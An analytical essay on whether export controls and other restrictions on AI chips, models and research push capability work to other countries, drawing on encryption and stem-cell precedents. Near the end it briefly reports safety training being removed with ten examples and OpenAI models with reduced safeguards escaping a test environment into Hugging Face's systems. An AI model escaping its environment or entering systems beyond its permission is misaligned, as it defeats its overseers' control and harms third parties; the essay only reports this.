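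The controls most obviously moved work in the chip industry itself. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may order from Huawei, which can then hire more engineers in China. But China had subsidised its chip industry for years before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway.

### What Chinese developers say the shortage cost them

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled the best American ones in early 2025, has been unusually open about its lack of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because its training run was smaller.

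In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the best American ones within three to five years. Lin said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research.

Outside estimates also suggest that a shortage of chips has held models back, although the shortage is a convenient excuse for developers whose models are weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each model and combines the results of many tests into one capability score. Some of the models below are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

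| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
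| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

(Epoch AI calls its operation counts for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.)

A small training run does not prove that a company was short of chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot used less than a tenth of the computing that went into GPT-5, which fits what the developers say about a chip shortage. But OpenAI used about as little for gpt-oss-120b, and it had no trouble buying chips.

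### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Some restricted chips reached China anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

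Work done on smuggled chips stays in China, where the export controls were supposed to prevent it. Smuggling therefore reduces the amount of work prevented without adding to the amount displaced.

The controls govern where a company ships a chip, but generally not who rents the use of it over the internet. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Each drive held 80 terabytes of training data, for a total of 4,800 terabytes. The engineers' company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and planned to train its model there and bring the result home.

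This is a clear case of displacement. The company did the computing in Malaysia because it could not get the chips in China. Very little else moved, since the engineers went home, their employer was still Chinese, and Nvidia still sold the chips. It is harder to say how much of the rented computing in Southeast Asia has the same cause, because large Chinese companies also have customers there and would have wanted data centres nearby anyway.

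### Whether scarcity made developers more efficient

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best evidence that the controls changed how people did the work. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chip with the slower connections. A common way to train a large model is to split each calculation between several chips, which then exchange results at every step. In a paper on the hardware, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they avoided this method during training because the H800's connections were too slow for it. Nvidia slowed the connections only to satisfy the export rules, so the rules clearly caused this design choice.

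Most gains in efficiency are harder to trace to the controls. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reuses part of one calculation across each group of four layers in the network. Its model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, says this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 2.9 for the longest inputs. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* credits the model's success to such engineering rather than massive computing power. A city government has reason to promote that explanation. Every AI company also wants lower computing bills, whether or not it is short of chips.

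Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much training computation. Scarcity may have contributed, but Kimi K2.5 also came out more than six months later, when everyone's methods had improved. Some developers also save effort by training on the outputs of closed models. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation for its score, so GPT-5, which used about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, is probably a fairer comparison.

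The chip shortage may also have made open release more attractive. A company that publishes its weights does not need enough chips to serve all its users, because other companies can run the model for them. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through a single marketplace within days of its release. But companies have other reasons to publish weights, since Meta had done so in the United States without a chip shortage, and open release helps a little-known company find users.

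### Whether the gap widened or narrowed

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls backfired. They write that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening rules, and that the rules may have sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper systems and give them away.

Defenders of the controls answer that the gap would have narrowed further without them. If DeepSeek could do so much with 2,048 weakened chips, it might have done more with a larger number of better ones. The narrowing since 2022 is compatible with both views, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chips they wanted.

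The controls also take time to have an effect, since a company can keep using its chips for years after a rule stops it buying more. DeepSeek built R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on top of V3, and it could have bought V3's chips legally before October 2023. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 sets of tests, found that open-weight models came closest to the closed ones around the time of R1. If the gap has grown since, the controls could be starting to take effect, but the vast sums American companies have spent on data centres could also explain it.

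Tests of hacking skills show the opposite trend. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, while two released in 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind.

The controls probably slowed some Chinese work, given what the developers say and the lengths to which companies went to get chips, but there is no good estimate of how much. The controls could have made China's models better than they would otherwise have been, but only if the gains from forced efficiency outweighed the loss of the chips, and nobody has shown that.

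### The 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI models as well as chips. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models (those trained with at least 10^26 operations). Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could mostly receive the weights without a licence.

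The rule exempted all models with published weights, however much computing had gone into them. Oddly, this meant a developer could escape the control by publishing its weights, which made them available to anyone abroad. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since foreigners could download the better model. (Clinton's encryption order had ruled out this kind of reasoning.) The threshold was meant to rise as open-weight models improved.

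Among the models in the table, only Grok 4 would have crossed the threshold, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Kimi K2.5 used about one seventeenth of the computation needed to cross it.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Since the licence requirement never took effect, it provides almost no evidence about displacement.

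### The order of June 2026

A little over a year later, the same administration restricted two models directly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was for selected organisations. The order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

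The government was concerned that someone could get around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models could produce the same results. Anthropic obeyed, but it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

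The 2025 rule would have controlled copies of a model's weights, but the June order also covered people who only sent questions to a model running on Anthropic's computers.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. The company also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating methods of getting around a model's safeguards.

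The order cannot have prevented much AI research, because it lasted only 18 days and researchers could keep working with Anthropic's slightly older models or with those of its competitors. A longer ban might have done more damage inside American companies, since as many as 70% of the technical staff at leading AI labs are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Many of these people are presumably American citizens, whom the order did not affect. The others would have had good reason to look for work elsewhere, but 18 days gave them little time to change jobs or move abroad.

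### What Z.ai could have done in a day

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen within two days of the order. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its new Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "none of this was coincidence" and regard all three announcements as responses to American policy.

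They may be right about the announcements, but the order cannot be why Z.ai built GLM-5.2. The model has 753 billion parameters, and nobody trains and tests a model that size overnight. Its release around the middle of June also fitted Z.ai's usual schedule. By Epoch AI's dates, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 came out at intervals of 83, 51 and 55 days, and GLM-5.2 followed 67 days after GLM-5.1.

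Z.ai had time to change its publicity for GLM-5.2 after the order. Willison notes that the model went only to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service on 13 June, and that the weights followed on 16 June. In the model card for that release, Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Park calls the timing deliberate in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*. The four days between the order and the release of the weights were certainly enough to write a slogan or bring the release forward a little. But Z.ai had published the weights of earlier models too, so the order probably did not decide whether GLM-5.2 would be open.

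Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 62 days after GLM-5.2, which again matches its normal pace. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, the new version used the same base model, and all its gains came from further training. Two months is long enough for the order to have influenced that training, but there is no sign that it did.

Some of the other examples are older than the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, but both did so in 2025. The two countries may have chosen Qwen out of a general wish to depend less on American companies, or just because it was good and free.

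### National projects that cite the order

If the order displaced capability work (research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more), the evidence should appear later, in new budgets, laboratories and jobs. Politicians and industry groups used the order to argue for all three. The European AI Forum, an industry body, called for a summit on AI independence the day after the order.

The best evidence of a government reacting comes from India. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that officials began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to limit the harm from any future American restriction. By 14 June people were also proposing a national fund of $5 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). The strategy and the proposed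 fund are not yet research, and India already had a national AI programme.

Europe announced more money, but most of its plans were under way before 12 June. Britain named the first companies in its £500 million Sovereign AI programme in April, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). The European Commission published a package of measures on technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, as the newsletter Sunday CET points out.

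On 19 June the Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (MLex's *EU funds open-source AI model to advance global position* (2026)). The group won a competition that the Commission must have started well before the order, since one week is too short to invite and judge entries.

In July, the German innovation agency SPRIND (2026) announced the ten teams it had selected for a €125 million challenge to build European rivals to the leading AI labs. The teams had presented their plans at the end of June, after a call that drew applicants from more than 30 countries. On 30 July, the Commission invited bids to build at least seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped private investors would add €20 billion (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform,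 2026). It had announced the gigafactory plan in early 2025.

The order may still have made these projects larger or easier to defend. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, it reinforced an existing belief that the United States was unreliable. Counting any of this as displacement would require an estimate of how much smaller the European budgets would have been without the order, and nobody has made one.

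New money may also go toward securing access to AI rather than building more capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems. They think most other countries can realistically run and adapt models under their own control, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. A country that responds to a cutoff by running and adapting existing models gains security of supply without doing much of the work that the restriction held back.

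### How far behind open-weight models are

People who doubt that restrictions can work often cite how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

| Measured by | Date | Abilities tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
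| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

The October figure is for GLM-5.3 and comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The December figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares the best open-weight models from China and the United States with earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

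*How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to real ability, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

Test scores can also show a gap that is not visible when the lag is given in months. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers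 would have got less help from those models than these results suggest.

None of these lags measures displacement, because they compare two groups of developers under the same rules. Suppose open-weight models are three months behind, and a new rule delays every American release by two months. The lag would fall to one month even if foreign developers did no extra work. If foreign developers relied on American models to train their own, they might slow down as well, and the lag could stay at three months while everyone made less progress.

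The lag of open-weight models also differs from China's lag, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models, such as Ergo, are American. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet Ergo lagged by almost twice as many days as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Money, skill and willingness to publish a good model evidently matter as well as access to chips. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

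Months are also an awkward unit for measuring the lag. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its capability scale, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders start to improve twice as fast, the same 8-point difference becomes a lag of two months. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 days had passed.

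These figures are too early to show an effect of the June order. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had almost certainly begun training the model before anyone knew that the United States would cut off access to Fable.

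## How far the two cases carry over to AI

The recent controls on AI are too new to have clear results, so people on both sides reason from older cases, and above all from encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods but badly on software, and that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". The argument runs roughly as follows:

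1. Strong encryption was software, which people could copy and send abroad at almost no cost.
2. For that reason, the American export controls failed.
3. An AI model is also a file that people can copy.
4. Restrictions on AI will therefore fail too, and the work will carry on elsewhere.

Export controls on cryptography failed to keep strong encryption from people who looked for it, but they probably slowed its everyday use for years. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about AI in reply to critics who call controls futile. They write that a restriction may fail in the end, but "it fails slowly", and a country that goes without the best models for months or years suffers real harm.

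The third premise holds only for finished models whose weights are public or stolen. The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. When someone copies a model, no new capability work takes place abroad, just as PGP's programmers stayed in the United States while volunteers in Norway scanned their book. Easy copying is a reason to expect that people will get around restrictions on access, but it is weak evidence of where they will build the next model.

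Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude from encryption that controls lose their effect as experts move to countries with better pay and more powerful computers. They may be right about AI, but encryption is a poor example, since very few programmers emigrated because of the controls.

The argument is stronger for ideas than for files. AI researchers publish a lot and often change employers, so a method invented in one place soon turns up in others. Unlike a copied file, a new method helps a foreign developer do new work. But the developer still needs enough chips to use it, and Gomes relies on this point. Gomes accepts that licences and export controls can reduce some risks, and wants governments to build checks into AI chips because governments cannot stop files from spreading.

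### Copying a model and training a new one

Using a copy of a large AI model is harder than using a copy of PGP, which ran on an ordinary personal computer. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Smaller models run on consumer hardware, and the price of running a model of a given ability falls quickly. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. The comparison with encryption is therefore fairly good for finished models, and it is getting better.

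Two Australians working from public documents could replace an encryption library, but training a leading AI model takes hardware and power that two programmers could not supply on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

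These costs are a barrier only to building the most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs $1 billion of computing today will need $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, even if chips get no cheaper. A restriction that keeps everyone below a particular level of ability therefore gets harder to enforce each year, as more developers can afford to reach it.

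Gomes treats DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot stop capable models from appearing. That seems right, but R1 came from a company with thousands of good chips that it could have bought legally, so R1 is weaker evidence about developers without such chips.

### What decides how much work moves

Several features of a technology and of the rule that restricts it affect how much work moves elsewhere.

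| | Strong encryption | hESC research | Training frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of entry | A few programmers with ordinary computers | A laboratory with trained staff | Billions of dollars of chips, plus power |
| Copying | Almost free | Laboratories can share cells, but each experiment takes new work | Easy for published weights, but each new model needs more training |
| Movement of people | Very few emigrated | Few emigrated | Little evidence so far |
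| Permissive places with money | Many, since the work needed little money | Britain, Singapore and others, plus American states and donors | China, and few others that can do without American chips |
| What the rule restricts | Exports and help to foreigners | Federal money | Chip exports and, briefly, access to two models |
| Other countries | Many coordinated controls but exempted free software | Each set its own rules, some of them stricter | No shared limit on training |

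The entries for AI are the most open to dispute, starting with the movement of people. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. They blame American immigration rules for at least part of the fall, so the figures show that policy can change where AI researchers live, but not that researchers would leave to escape limits on their work.

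Researchers who left would need to go somewhere with enough chips. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Roger Pedersen could continue his stem cell research in Cambridge with a laboratory and a supply of cells, but an engineer who trains frontier models would not find a comparable cluster there. However, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that money alone cannot buy the leading laboratories' know-how. If a few people took that know-how to a Chinese company, their departure could matter far more than that of the same number of stem cell scientists.

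The number of national AI programmes also overstates how many places the work could go. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% of the projects in one index of such programmes have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. If the United States limited training at home and attached the same limit to its chips, most other countries could not easily take over the work. China is the main exception, and work moving there may be enough to undo much of the restriction.

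Satellite navigation is a more worrying precedent for those who hope restrictions will hold. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to cut off the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A restriction that provokes foreign governments like this could have a displacement rate above 100%. But Russia and China would probably have wanted navigation systems for their armed forces anyway, and Galileo did not begin offering services until 2016. Such a slow response leaves plenty of time for a restriction to have an effect.

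In the stem cell case, Germany, Italy and other countries that restricted the research itself fell much further behind than the United States, which limited only federal funding. The comparison suggests that a ban on certain AI work, whoever pays for it, would prevent more domestic research than either American policy did, but it does not show how much of that work other countries would take up.

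Controlling chips requires cooperation from fewer countries than controlling software did. One permissive country could supply the world with an encryption program. Leading AI chips depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates chip manufacturing, and ASML, the Dutch company that leads in making the machines that print them. A few governments can therefore restrict the supply, at least until China can make equally good chips in large numbers.

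### Which AI restrictions resemble which case

Controls on model weights most resemble the encryption controls, because nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that people would use theft and intermediaries to get around limits on who may download open models, as they have with the chip controls. It adds that the risk of releasing one more model depends on what else is available and to whom. China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups rely more heavily on open ones.

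Controls on access to a hosted model are easier to enforce, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. In June 2026 Anthropic could shut off Fable for everyone, which Phil Zimmermann could not have done with PGP. Users then have to find a substitute, so the effect of the controls depends on how good the next-best model is.

Withholding government money from AI research would resemble the stem cell policy, but it would have little effect on frontier training. University biologists depended heavily on the NIH, whereas leading AI companies rely on private money. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A cut in federal grants would mostly affect university researchers, who might end up like stem cell scientists at universities without rich donors.

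Neither case offers a good precedent for a mandatory wait. Such a wait restricts the work itself, as the German and Italian laws did, but ends after a few months. Moving a research group or building a data centre takes longer than that, so a single wait gives a company little reason to go abroad. Regular waits might give it more reason, unless the law also covered its foreign subsidiaries. The 1996 ban on technical assistance closed a similar gap for encryption.

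### A wait when a rival is three months behind

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies building frontier models be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve the next one (Parekh 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself and is delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

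Suppose the law imposes a 60-day wait on the leading company but not on a foreign rival three months behind, which is about how far the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in early December. Suppose also that the wait stops the leader's progress completely. This exaggerates its effect, because the leader's staff could keep working with older models.

The result depends on whether the rival's progress depends on the leader. An independent rival keeps advancing at its usual pace whatever the leader does. A dependent rival learns from the leader's models, for instance by training on their outputs, so it reaches each level three months after the leader. The table gives each developer's level in months of normal progress, counted from the leader's level when the wait begins.

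| Months since the wait began | Leader without the wait | Leader with the wait | Independent rival | Dependent rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If a developer with a three-month lead waits two months, an independent rival ends up one month behind. The rival has done no more work than it would have done anyway, so the displacement rate is zero. Critics of the wait would probably still point to the narrower gap as proof that the work had moved.

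The dependent rival also loses two months of progress. The displacement rate is −2 ÷ 2, or minus 100%, and the leader keeps its three-month lead. For the first three months, though, nobody could tell the two kinds of rival apart by measuring the gap, because the dependent one is still working through what the leader had already achieved.

A second 60-day wait would put the independent rival one month ahead. The two waits would delay the leader by four months, but the world's most advanced model by only three, and further waits would not add to that three-month delay. With an independent rival, the total delay cannot exceed the leader's original lead unless the rival's government imposes the same rule.

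Real companies fall between these extremes. Just Security's article says DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 model for inspiration and training, but DeepSeek's engineers also devised their own methods. A rival that gets half its progress from the leader would presumably lose some time, but less than the leader would.

The leader would also lose less than the table shows. If the new model would have made research 50% faster, two months without its help would set the leader back by one month of progress at the old pace, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back by about a week. The leader could still sell the new model in the meantime, so its customers would have no immediate reason to switch to a rival.

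The problem is harder for Anthropic's voluntary wait, because Anthropic's closest rivals include other American companies that have not promised to wait. If one of them is level with Anthropic and fully independent, the wait does not delay the frontier. This may be part of why the voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

### Who a delay holds back

A delay can also affect some people more than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model it already has, which has both harmful and protective uses. State agencies and organised criminals may be able to steal the model, train on its outputs or use a foreign one. The volunteers and small organisations that maintain and defend much of the world's software often have none of these options. Withholding the model can therefore delay defenders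 more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year, so the average time is 1/λ years. The extra capability that publication gives a group, t years later, is:

> extra capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute after time t. Commey's illustrative values of λ are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers would take about 13 months on average to get a substitute and defenders about 17. After one year, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps the defenders more.

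Other rates reverse this result. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances of not finding a substitute are 82% and 22%, so publication helps attackers almost four times as much as defenders. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and hardly any chance of finding a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. They may therefore be a better reason to withhold it than foreign governments are.

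Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access and publishing later in 31.3%, controlling access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and the share for controlling access ranges from 7.7% to 32.3% depending only on how wide a range of values Commey allows. Commey's model is more useful for showing what a developer should measure than for choosing a policy.

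One such quantity is how quickly defenders can act. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that selected defenders need an average of about five months to put protection in place. By Commey's formula, they would then have a 42% chance of finishing within a three-month head start and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. With a year's head start, the chance rises to about 70%.

Both older policies had the unequal effect Commey describes. The stem cell limits hurt universities without rich donors more than they hurt Harvard, and the encryption controls held back ordinary users more than experts. The NSA could tolerate experts having strong encryption, but an AI restriction aimed at a few capable attackers would fail if it did not hold them back.

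Commey's model covers only what happens after the developer has finished the AI model, so it cannot show whether withholding one AI model slows work on the next. A rival that depends on the leader's outputs might fall further behind if those outputs became harder to get.

### Whether displaced work is more dangerous

Opponents of restrictions often add that work moves to less careful people. If so, a restriction could increase the total danger even when it reduces the total amount of work. If a fraction r of the restricted work moves elsewhere and is k times as dangerous there, the restriction reduces the danger as long as r × k is less than 1. At a displacement rate of 20%, the displaced work would have to be five times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. At 50% it would have to be twice as dangerous, and at 100% any increase in danger would make the restriction harmful.

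Neither encryption nor stem cell research provides a value for k. An encryption program written in Brisbane was hardly more dangerous than one written in California, though American officials knew less about it. People who objected to destroying embryos objected to it wherever it happened.

Gomes argues that restrictions push AI use into places where hardly anyone can check it. As evidence, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees in their organisations were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore such bans, but not how many others obey them or whether those who ignore them do more harm than they would have done with permission.

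There is better evidence that safeguards are weak once a developer no longer controls its model. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. However, they did this both to an open model and to a closed one, using OpenAI's own service for customising models. The provider of a closed model can at least cut off a customer who removes its safeguards.

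Foreign developers may also build in fewer safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack systems. But American developers are not always a safe alternative. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Displaced AI work is plausibly more dangerous on average, but nobody has measured by how much.

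### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The NSA disputed these reports a few days later (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

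*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked for the pause, that it is unclear whether every company agreed, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some current encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

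The reported request goes further than the 1990s export controls and is closer to the limits on research itself that the NSA hoped for in the 1970s.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports closer cooperation with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings, so that there is time to protect vulnerable systems. But Goldwasser argues that cryptography becomes stronger when researchers try to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

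Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports Goldwasser's argument because a third might do the same. However, both are frontier companies with far more computing power than most others. A Chinese developer could repeat their work sooner if it did not need models and chips as good as theirs, but outsiders cannot judge whether it does while the findings are secret.

The officials' fear of theft, by contrast, is a reason for a pause. If China would get these results mainly by stealing them, a pause would slow China too by leaving it less to steal, as with the dependent rival in the example. But if Chinese researchers can find the weaknesses themselves, a pause would leave the United States with less warning of which systems to replace first.
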